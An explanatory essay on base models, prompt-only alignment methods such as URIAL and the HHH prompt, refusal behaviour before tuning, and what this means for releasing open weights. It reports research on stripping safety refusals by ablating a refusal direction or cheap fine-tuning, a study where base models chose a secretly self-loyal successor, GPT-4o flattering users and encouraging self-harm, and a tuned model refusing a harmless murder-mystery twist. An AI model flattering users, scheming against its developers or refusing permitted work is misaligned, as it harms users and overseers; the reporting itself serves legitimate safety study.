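# Aligning Base Models by Prompt Alone, and What It Means for Releasing Their Weights

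## Base models, safety tuning and the choice to release weights

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. The probabilities at each step depend on the text so far and on the weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, write this as f(x; θ), where x is the text and θ is the weights. The notation is useful because much of the dispute over releasing models is about who can change x and who can change θ.

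### From predicting text to answering questions

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. Training lowers the sum of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t in the text, where P is the probability that the model gave to the token at that position. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), such a run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is the base model, a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet tuned to act as an assistant.

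A base model continues whatever text it is given, including a question. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from GPT-3, the company's base model at the time. The prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. In the published reply, GPT-3 produced more requests like it, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and moving on to relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was trying to guess a pattern, as if the line were on a random web page. There, the line may well be part of a list of exercises, in which case the most likely next line is another exercise. The reply doesn't show that GPT-3 lacked the facts about the moon landing.

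Developers close this gap with further training, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model on the pairs. Someone might answer the moon-landing request with two plain sentences about astronauts and photographs. After training on many such pairs, the model is most likely to follow a request with an answer.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people instead compare two outputs for the same request, such as a short, clear account of the moon landing and a rambling one, and mark the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict those judgements. An algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights so that its outputs get higher predicted scores. OpenAI applied both steps to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Its reply to the moon-landing request begins "People went to the moon".

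A model that has had this further training is called a tuned model. In 2022, OpenAI's raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Yet the tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining, and OpenAI suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The general form of that idea, now known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability, and tuning mainly makes them accessible. The hypothesis fits current practice less well. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability since January 2025 have increasingly come from training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and from extra computing power at the time of use.

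Following instructions and refusing harmful ones are different skills. OpenAI noted in 2022 that a model that follows instructions better may also be easier to misuse, because it will follow harmful instructions too, and that the remedy was to make it refuse them. Base models have not had safety fine-tuning, the part of further training that aims to make a model decline harmful requests or handle them well.

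### The prompt, and who writes it

GPT-3 can be made to answer a request without changing θ. Suppose the prompt contains two other requests, each followed by a short, clear answer, and then the request about the moon landing. The most likely continuation of this pattern is another short, clear answer. Each pair of request and answer in the prompt is called a demonstration. In-context learning is when the model adjusts its output to demonstrations with no change to its weights. The effect lasts as long as the demonstrations stay in the prompt.

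So it matters who writes the prompt. Users reach a hosted model only through its developer's servers, and their message is only part of the prompt. The developer usually puts a system prompt (standing instructions that users often can't see) before the message, formats the conversation the way the tuning did, and can filter both the message and the reply. Business customers may write the system prompt themselves, but their requests still pass through servers where the developer can log them, block them or close the account.

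With open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, run and change, none of that applies. The user supplies the whole of x. They can leave out the system prompt, ignore the chat format, put in fifty demonstrations of their own, or write the first sentence of the answer for the model to continue. They can also change θ by training the model further. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially disable them. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it warned that some businesses would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into its hosted products.

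### Four ways to release a model

Developers who want outsiders to use a model have roughly four options.

- They can host it and publish no weights, as Anthropic does with Claude. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a copy that stays on the server. A hosted model need not be a tuned one: GPT-3 was a base model, and OpenAI sold access to it while reviewing customers' applications, filtering outputs and monitoring for misuse.
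- They can publish tuned weights and keep the base model back. The inventory of 23 open-weight models in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) has no base model for either size of gpt-oss.
- They can publish base and tuned weights together. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, lists both versions of its V4-Flash model side by side on the hosting site Hugging Face, and its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the base models a comparison of their own. A single family can mix the two policies. The same inventory pairs a base with a tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3 at 14 billion weights, and has only the tuned version at 32 billion.
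- They can widen access in stages, or open it only to people they have vetted. Casper and colleagues describe partial access as a trial period, in which the developer watches for unexpected uses and can still change the safeguards or the release plan. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes making this the rule, with the degree of openness depending on demonstrated safety and on context.

Most developers who publish a model's weights keep the training code and data private, although people often call these models "open source". Everything discussed below involves only running and prompting a model, which requires just the weights and hardware.

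Releasing weights has substantial benefits. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who could never afford to train such a model, speakers of languages that the large companies neglect, and organisations that must keep their data in-house. Companies disagree about how to weigh these benefits against the risks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed models at the frontier, and NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open ones. These labels are loose, since OpenAI also released the weights of gpt-oss.

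### Publication runs in one direction

A developer that withholds a model's weights can release them later, but it cannot recall them once they are released. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of managing risk from open weights.

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show how fixing a hosted model differs from fixing one whose weights are public. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, and since every user reached the model through its servers, the change applied to all of them. The larger gpt-oss model, whose weights OpenAI released, had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. Had testers found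 a comparable fault there, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but they could have kept using the old one.

Hosting sites can remove a model, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual misusers, who may not find another copy. Someone determined will look for one on another site or a private disk. Modified versions spread the same way, so one person who removes a model's safeguards can supply the modified version to everyone else who wants it.

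If researchers discover a dangerous ability in a hosted model six months after launch, the developer can act on the discovery. If the weights have been published, the same discovery is mostly useful as a warning about the next release. A developer who is unsure therefore has a reason to wait, regardless of how likely harm is, because waiting keeps open the choice between publishing the weights and withholding them. However, waiting also delays the benefits of release.

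### The argument from prompts to release

If demonstrations can do part of the work of tuning, and if people who download weights write their own prompts, something seems to follow for release policy. The argument has three premises:

1. A few demonstrations make a base model act as an assistant.
2. Other demonstrations steer the same model elsewhere just as well.
3. Whoever holds the weights writes the prompt.

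From these, three conclusions are supposed to follow:

1. Releasing a base model releases everything that a prompt can get out of it.
2. Safety fine-tuning of released weights adds little.
3. Developers and governments should judge a release by what the weights can do, and not by how the model behaves by default.

The claim about assistants rests mainly on work by Lin and colleagues, whose method, URIAL, gets assistant-like answers from base models with a system prompt and about three styled demonstrations. Prompt-only alignment means making a base model helpful and harmless by its prompt alone. Earlier evidence pointed the other way, since raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 even when OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prefix meant to put it into an "instruction-following mode". How much a prompt can replace tuning may therefore depend on the model, the prompt and the task.

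That other demonstrations work "just as well" is another empirical claim. In-context learning has no built-in bias towards politeness, so prompts can probably steer a base model towards bad behaviour as well as good. But pretraining text covers some kinds of behaviour more than others, so success with helpful answers does not establish equal success with harmful ones. The claim about who writes the prompt is true almost by definition and, if anything, too weak, because whoever holds the weights can also retrain them.

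The conclusion about base models is hard to deny if read literally. If a prompt can produce some output and everyone can write prompts, everyone can produce that output. Its importance depends on how useful the output is. A few demonstrations can set the tone and format of a reply, but a reply that sounds expert can still be wrong. The argument needs to distinguish a disposition, which is what a model tends to do by default, from an ability, which it may show only under the right elicitation (drawing out an ability through prompting, tuning or tools). Demonstrations plainly change what a model tends to do, but it takes further evidence to establish that the model had useful dangerous knowledge for them to bring out.

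The three premises do not establish the conclusion about safety fine-tuning, because all three could be true and a developer could still publish only the tuned weights. Users would then have no base model to prompt, and the premises don't cover how demonstrations affect a model after safety fine-tuning. There is, however, plenty of other evidence for the conclusion. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* collects experiments in which researchers removed safety training by fine-tuning, in one case from the 70-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing, and concludes that such training is shallow and cheap to reverse once weights are public. The conclusion may well be right, then, but for reasons that have little to do with in-context learning. How much safety fine-tuning matters also depends on the user. Bengio and colleagues observe that many people have neither the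 skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and these people get the model's default behaviour.

Some developers already accept this conclusion about how to judge a release, and they too reached it by thinking about fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, says a "key flaw" of earlier evaluations is that they tested only the released version of a model. OpenAI instead fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then measured the result. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a similar step for Apertus, a fully open multilingual model. Before release, the Apertus team makes versions of each candidate with the refusals edited out of the weights, tests them, and gives outside evaluators access to them.

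Worst-case evaluation measures what a capable user could get out of released weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for it for open-weight models but states that nobody yet knows how to do it rigorously. If a tester fails to draw out an ability, the model may lack it, or the tester may not have had enough skill or budget to find it. Even a perfect measurement would not show the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools.

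## What base models do without tuning or examples

Refusal is a good test of whether base models have anything resembling values before safety fine-tuning, because researchers had commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only in fine-tuning. If pretraining gives a model only knowledge and fluency, as people often think, a base model should help build a bomb as readily as it helps with a harmless request, provided that it answers at all.

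A base model does nothing without a prompt, so any test of its defaults has to choose one. Testers who use no demonstrations usually write something like "User:" before the request and "Assistant:" after it. An ideal predictor would treat these labels as evidence about who is speaking:

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(y | x, c)

Here x is the prompt, y is the continuation, and c ranges over the kinds of speaker or document that might have produced the prompt. The formula describes good prediction, not how a model works internally. It shows how a model with no values of its own could still have default behavior, because the word "Assistant" makes some speakers more likely than others, and the continuation would tend to reflect their habits.

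### Refusals before safety fine-tuning

*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested three base models and a tuned version of each on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The base models were Qwen 1.5 with half a billion weights, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion and Meta's LLaMA 1 with 7 billion. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

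On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the tuned models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, whereas a model that produced apologies at random would refuse both kinds equally often.

The other 52% can't be read as the rate of harmful help, because matching opening phrases can miss a refusal in unusual words, and some replies were useless (LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the request). The prompts also differed between models. Qwen's base model handled the tuned model's chat format unchanged, but Gemma's mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense until the experimenters changed the format slightly. Kissane and colleagues advise against relying on the exact rates, because small edits to a prompt can greatly change a base model's output.

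They also looked for a mechanism. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The experimenters averaged these over 32 harmful requests and over 32 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a "refusal direction", r. Adding a multiple of r to the activations at one layer pushed the base models' refusals of harmful requests above 88%, and could make them refuse harmless requests too. To remove the direction, the experimenters replaced each activation a with

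a − (a · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. This all but abolished refusals in the base versions of Qwen and Gemma. A direction taken from the tuned model worked in the base model as well, so in these two families tuning seems to strengthen a mechanism that pretraining had already built. LLaMA 1 was different: adding a direction induced refusals in the base model, but removing one did not stop them.

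### Where the refusals could come from

ChatGPT transcripts in the training data may explain some base models' refusals, but models can evidently learn to refuse without them. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, people posted its replies, including refusals, across the web. A base model trained on those pages may predict that an "Assistant" talks like ChatGPT. This could apply to Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, which both came out after the launch. But Meta collected the web text for LLaMA 1 before the launch, and LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests. A commenter on the post reported that Pythia 12B, an older model whose training text is public, refused 13%.

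Transcripts may still explain the style of the refusals. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma often refused much as a tuned model would. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while its tuned counterpart, Vicuna, moralised at length. Steering LLaMA 1 with its own refusal direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims that it doesn't understand or can't help. However, LLaMA 1 is weaker than Gemma 2, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its earlier date from the effect of its lower ability.

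Developers may also have put assistant-like text into pretraining on purpose. Commenters on the post pointed out that Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes including instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models in pretraining. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce unsafe content. Removing most of the harmful answers from a corpus makes a refusal a more likely continuation of a harmful request, even if nobody adds any refusals.

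Training text also contains ordinary human refusals, in emails, novels and forum threads, and people turn down alarming requests more often than dull ones. One commenter remarked that a base model would probably predict a "henchman" to be less scrupulous than an "assistant". In the formula above, changing the label changes P(c | x). Pythia's behaviour fits this account. When the commenter added Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant and does not mention safety, Pythia's refusals of harmful requests rose from 13% to 100%. Many of these refusals were incompetent, though, and the 100% rate is hard to interpret without the rate for harmless requests under the same prompt.

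Human refusals are probably enough to explain why base models refuse at all, but the transcripts and the deliberate additions better explain why newer base models sound so much like tuned ones. The study can't show how much each contributes, because it covers only three models and there is little public information about how two of the developers trained theirs.

### Learning from answers without questions

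Refusing a harmful request requires a model to have registered what the request was. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested more directly whether pretraining teaches models to process instructions. An and colleagues took the pairs used in supervised fine-tuning and deleted the requests. Their method, response tuning, minimises

−Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

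over the tokens y of the answer alone. The model sees thousands of good answers and never learns which question any of them belongs to.

They applied response tuning to four base models with 2 to 9 billion weights, using only the answers from three standard fine-tuning datasets, and then asked the models 805 ordinary questions. Human raters accepted between 81% and 97% of the replies, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 86% to 99% after normal fine-tuning on pairs of requests and answers, and 1% to 6% for the untuned base models. Since response tuning never links a request to an answer, the models must have learned that link in pretraining, perhaps from sources such as question-and-answer sites.

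Models tuned on instruction-response pairs did follow instructions somewhat more precisely. When a response-tuned model was asked to write exam questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons, it put the keywords first and used commas. On a test that breaks requests into separate requirements, Llama 3.1 met 69% of the requirements when response-tuned and 77% when tuned normally.

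In an experiment more directly relevant to safety, An and colleagues added 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary answers, again without the requests that had prompted them. Llama 3.1 trained on one such mixture refused 85% of unsafe requests, up from 38% without the added refusals. The training showed the model how to word a refusal, but the model identified which requests to refuse without being given examples. It also refused 29% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 13% for a normally tuned model. The effect was much weaker in Mistral 7B, which was trained on a different dataset with the same number of refusals. It refused 39% of unsafe requests after response tuning and 87% after normal tuning.

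Response tuning changes the weights, so its results don't show how a base model behaves by default. But a version of the method works in the prompt. Base models shown only sample answers, without the questions, scored about as well as those shown both, and far better than those given labels but no examples.

### Instruction data in current "base" models

All of this evidence is open to doubt because the base models' pretraining text may have included examples of assistants answering requests. An and colleagues reply that the untuned models answered badly in the experiment's chat format, which suggests that pretraining contained little text in that format. This is weak evidence, because a developer can include such examples in another format. The researchers provide better evidence by repeating the experiment on OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers report that its pretraining text contained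 no such examples.

That model's successors would not have been suitable for the same purpose. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes them, now ends pretraining with midtraining, a shorter stage on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of text. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the midtraining pool for OLMo 2 included 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of academic test questions rewritten as instructions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's report on the next generation of models, lists a mix of 100 billion tokens for the base model. About 6% is instruction data, some of it from a dataset made for supervised fine-tuning, and about 8% is worked reasoning, much of it written by other models. The developers included both kinds to prepare the model for later tuning.

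They also included instruction and reasoning data because it improved benchmark scores. In a comparison of two mixes of equal size, the one with this data raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Developers who compete on such scores will be tempted to include it too.

*Olmo 3* also shows why a chat format is a poor test of whether a base model has seen instruction data. When the training data included the special markers that open and close each chat turn, the base model emitted them in its answers. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the grading program could no longer read the answers. So the developers removed the markers and separated the turns with blank lines. A base model trained this way may respond poorly to a chat format even though it has seen more than a million instruction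 examples.

Most training text is private, so it is harder to establish how common this is across the industry. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a growing number of mainstream models include instruction data at this stage. *OctoThinker* (2025) also calls the practice increasingly common, and found that a share of just 1% instruction data improved the results of later reinforcement learning. *BLEUBERI* (2025), however, judged that Llama 3.1 8B had probably seen little or no instruction data, unlike Qwen, and gave it preliminary fine-tuning so that it could handle chat-style prompts. That judgment is inferred from behaviour, but if it is right, it strengthens the response-tuning result, since Llama 3.1 was one of the four models.

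At least one developer, the American company Arcee AI, now advertises a base model as free of instruction data. It published three versions of a model with about 400 billion weights: a chat model, a "Base" and a "TrueBase". *Trinity Large* states that most base releases have instruction data "baked in" and that TrueBase has none. TrueBase is a copy of the weights from partway through pretraining, after 10 trillion of 17 trillion tokens. *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, the page that accompanies the weights, recommends it for studying what large models learn from pretraining data alone.

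### Text about AI

Pretraining text can shape a base model's default behavior even if it contains no conversations. It includes novels about murderous computers, news about chatbots and research papers on how AI might deceive its makers. If a prompt describes the model as an AI, all of this becomes evidence about what that AI character would do next.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained with added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The models then chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor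 could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The figures show how often the base models picked the misaligned action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Scenarios that they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
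| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the web-text model leans only slightly towards good behaviour, and the model trained on extra stories of bad AI is close to random. Those stories made no difference on scenarios that the documents did not cover. These results give little support to the popular worry that writing about dangerous AI creates it, although the gain from filtering is some evidence for that worry. The positive documents had a much larger effect, which carried over to new scenarios.

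The effect also persisted after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same fine-tuning, including safety examples, and tested them with a system prompt that encouraged good behaviour. The model trained with positive documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the web-text model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training achieved most of the benefit.

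Choosing between two answers is very different from acting, the models are small, and pretraining cost too much to repeat. The scenarios also concern deception and power-seeking, so the experiment can't show where refusals of harmful requests come from. But it changes one factor at a time, which the comparison of Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA could not do, and it shows that a developer can give a base model a disposition before any tuning begins.

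### What counts as a base model

Base models are usually defined by training stage. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test reasoning in base models, counts midtraining as part of pretraining. It describes midtraining as further training on unlabelled text, typically from a particular domain.

Olmo 3's base model qualifies as a base model if the term is defined by training stage. But its midtraining text includes requests paired with answers, from a dataset that its developers had built for fine-tuning. If they had trained the model on the same examples later and called that step supervised fine-tuning, the result would count as a tuned model.

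One could instead require that the training text contain no requests paired with answers. Almost no model would qualify, because the web is full of forum threads and exam papers with answer keys. TrueBase would very likely fail too. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes about 6.5 trillion tokens of web text that other models had rephrased, in some cases as questions and answers. According to the report, every phase of pretraining drew on the same mixture, with more mathematics and code in the later phases. Arcee can therefore truthfully say that TrueBase has had no instruction data even if it was trained on a lot of machine-written question-and-answer text.

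A definition based on purpose works better. It would exclude a model if its developer had added text to make it behave as an assistant. TrueBase would qualify, since the rephrasing was meant to make the text denser and more accessible, but Olmo 3 would not. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI is harder to classify. Those documents, which include news articles, lectures and science fiction, don't teach a model to follow instructions, but they were meant to change how it acts when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. They changed that behavior more than the later safety fine-tuning did. Outsiders also can't determine purpose from the weights, so they would have to rely on the developer's account.

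It seems best to keep defining base models by training stage, which at least matches how developers label their releases, and to ask separately what the pretraining text contained. The answer affects how to interpret prompting experiments. If three demonstrations turn LLaMA 1 into a passable assistant, they have elicited behaviour learned from text that predates ChatGPT. If they do the same for Olmo 3, the instruction data in its midtraining may contribute as much as the demonstrations.

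## Turning a base model into an assistant with a few examples

A year before ChatGPT, researchers at the AI company Anthropic wanted a general-purpose assistant to experiment on. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made one by giving a base model a long prompt. The prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and an assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without preparation, before they had any tests to optimise it for.

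They called it the HHH prompt, for "helpful, honest, and harmless", and tried it on models with up to 52 billion weights. In one test, a model had to pick the better of two responses to a query, in about 200 cases. It picked the response a with the higher value of

log [P(a | q) / P(a)]

where q is the query and P(a) is the probability of the response with no query before it. The prompt improved these choices, and larger models gained more from it. It could confuse small models, whose scores on programming tests fell, while the two largest did somewhat better on those tests with the prompt than without it.

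None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a request or resisting manipulation. Yet the prompted models picked harmless responses more often, and in open conversation they often avoided harmful behaviour. This fits the evidence that base models learn in pretraining to refuse some harmful requests.

### Moving the prompt into the weights

The prompt was expensive to use. It filled most of the 8,192 tokens that the models could read at once. Askell and colleagues therefore developed context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it. The training minimises

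D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the copy being trained. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The original model gets the prompt followed by the text, while the copy gets only the text. Training adjusts the copy's weights until its predictions are close to the original's.

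Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would have a different effect from putting them in the prompt. For example, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning it on that list would instead make it better at predicting counting sequences, without making it especially likely to start a new text with 64.

People preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so distillation lost little. For this kind of behaviour, a prompt and a change to the weights are nearly interchangeable. Askell and colleagues still expected prompting to have serious limits. A prompted model imitates the assistants in its training text, and it may imply that it can book a flight because a capable assistant could.

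### How URIAL works

By 2023, researchers could download good base models along with tuned versions for comparison. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) used the base version of Meta's Llama 2 and a store of 9,716 requests, each with an answer written by GPT-3.5. For each new question, a search program added the most similar stored requests and their answers to the prompt. Lin and colleagues then found that a fixed prompt worked better than this kind of search, provided its answers were in the right style. Their method, URIAL, builds the prompt in three steps.

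1. The system prompt comes first. It announces a list of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, with the queries under one heading and the answers under another. It then describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, asks for detailed and well-structured answers, forbids harmful content and permits the assistant to decline controversial topics.
2. Three demonstrations follow. One asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer declines, sympathises, and suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft. Another asks how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the last asks for common types of renewable energy. The answers to these two open with a greeting, give a numbered list with a short label and an explanation for each item, and close with a summary or a caution and an offer of further help.
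3. The user's question goes under the same heading as the earlier queries, with an answer heading after it. The base model continues from there.

The system prompt and the demonstrations come to 1,011 tokens, or 671 words. Because they never change, the computer can process them once and reuse the result. For a longer conversation, the user adds the earlier exchanges to the prompt as further demonstrations.

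The numbered lists and friendly closings imitate ChatGPT. Lin and colleagues had noticed that people often disliked base models' answers when the prompt used plain demonstrations, even if the answers had no factual errors.

### Which tokens tuning changes

The idea for URIAL came from comparing base models with their tuned versions token by token. Lin and colleagues had the tuned model answer a question, always taking its most probable token. Then, at each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, and ranked the base model's candidates for the next token by probability. The tuned model's token has a place in this ranking, called its base rank. They called a position unshifted if the base rank was 1, marginal if it was 2 or 3, and shifted if it was greater than 3.

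One example is the question of who created Superman. The tuned version of Llama 2 thanked the user for asking and named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, "two American comic book artists and writers". After the words "comic book", the tuned model gave "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. The base model gave "writers" 58%, a fragment that could begin "creators" 16%, and "artists" 13%. Because "artists" has a base rank of 3, the position is marginal. The base model would most likely have written "writers" here, and the answer would have been just as true.

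Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tuned model's tokens were the ones the base model ranked most likely, and 92.2% were in its top three. The rest were concentrated early in the answers and were much more often words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember" than names, dates or other facts. Three pairs of models with 7 billion weights gave similar results. Lin and colleagues took this as direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

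The percentages make the two models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model always reads the tuned model's words before predicting the next one. The 92.2% describes agreement about how to continue an assistant's answer, but a base model mainly has trouble starting one. After "Thank you for asking! The", it continues fluently into an answer. Without that opening, it may repeat the question or invent another.

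Counting tokens also gives every token the same weight. The commonly shifted tokens include "sorry" and "cannot", which are hard to call stylistic when a single "cannot" can make the difference between help and a refusal.

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) has since measured how much a few tokens can matter in reasoning models. It compares Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The base model's next-token probabilities were almost the same as one version's at more than 83% of positions and the other's at more than 98%. The base model then wrote solutions to AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with the next token taken from a trained model wherever the two disagreed strongly. For the version that training had changed less, replacing about 38 tokens per solution, or 4% of the total, raised accuracy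 from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. Conversely, inserting about 29 base-model tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered its accuracy to 8%. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable.

This training usually favours tokens that the base model already ranks highly. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts their average rank in the base model between 2.1 and 2.4. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), a base model performed almost as well as the fully trained one when it received only the first 20 tokens of reasoning from a model with a simplified version of the trained weights. But in all these experiments a trained model chose the tokens. Someone who has only the base model doesn't know where to use its second choice instead of its first, and a general prompt gives only imprecise control over that.

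The training method also affects which words shift. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) applied the base-rank measure to two versions of Qwen3-14B trained on mathematics by different methods. Reinforcement learning mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So". Supervised fine-tuning shifted many kinds of words, including some irrelevant to the task.

### URIAL's scores on single questions

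Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones from existing collections. GPT-4 scored the answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored the answers to the harmful requests for safety on the same scale. The overall score is the average of these six scores.

| Base model | Overall: question template only | Overall: URIAL | Overall: tuned version | Safety: question template only | Safety: URIAL | Safety: tuned version |
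|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 | 1.57 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 | – | 4.92 | 4.75 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 | 1.50 | 4.96 | 5.00 |

The prompt raised Llama-2-70B's safety score from 1.50 to 4.96, almost level with that of a version Meta had trained with human feedback. But the prompt doesn't change the weights, so the score is still 1.50 when anyone runs the model without those 1,011 tokens.

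URIAL's lead over the tuned versions is less certain than its lead over the bare template. When human raters compared 100 pairs of answers, they called 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the Llama-2-70B pairs a tie. They preferred URIAL in 20% and 17% of pairs, which was most of the remainder. GPT judges also score depth and engagement, and numbered lists and friendly closings probably raise those scores.

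The tuned Llama models may have been at a disadvantage as well. Lin and colleagues ran them with Meta's recommended system prompt, which stresses safety. In one of their examples, the tuned 70-billion-weight model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery because it might promote harm, while the base model with URIAL offered ten. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, ran the tuned Llama 2 models with and without a system prompt, and all three sizes scored higher on a test of conversation without it. The smallest scored 5.71 without it and 4.99 with it.

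The tuned models also had faults. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the tuned Mistral-7B answered no, while the base model with URIAL correctly named Meta. Lin and colleagues suggest that tuning can make a model lose knowledge. They don't propose URIAL as a general replacement for tuning, which they say may still be needed for mathematics, programming and interactive agents.

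### Which parts of the prompt matter

URIAL adds rules, demonstrations and a layout together, so its scores don't show which of them improve the responses. Huang and colleagues tested the system prompt, the demonstrations and the format (the headings and marks that separate queries from answers) in different combinations on 200 of the same requests, with GPT-4o as judge. These are the results for the smallest and largest base versions of Llama 2.

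| Contents of the prompt | 7B: overall | 7B: safety | 70B: overall | 70B: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.91 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.16 |
| Format | 2.60 | 1.47 | 2.98 | 1.74 |
| Format and system prompt | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.81 | 4.43 |
| Format and demonstrations | 4.30 | 4.75 | 4.79 | 4.97 |
| All three | 4.19 | 4.97 | 4.83 | 5.00 |

The demonstrations matter most. The 7-billion-parameter model with demonstrations beats the model ten times its size without them. The system prompt mainly improves safety, and it makes the smaller model somewhat less helpful. The format alone makes both models less safe, probably because they then answer harmful requests instead of rambling.

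The larger model, Llama-2-70B, can learn to decline harmful requests from either the rules or the demonstrations. It scores 4.43 on safety with only the rules and 4.97 with only the demonstrations. Lin and colleagues also tried a version of URIAL that kept the rules but had only the demonstration about renewable energy. Llama-2-70B scored 4.88 with this version, although the prompt contained no example of a refusal. The smaller model scores only 3.19 with the rules alone, so it seems to depend more on demonstrations.

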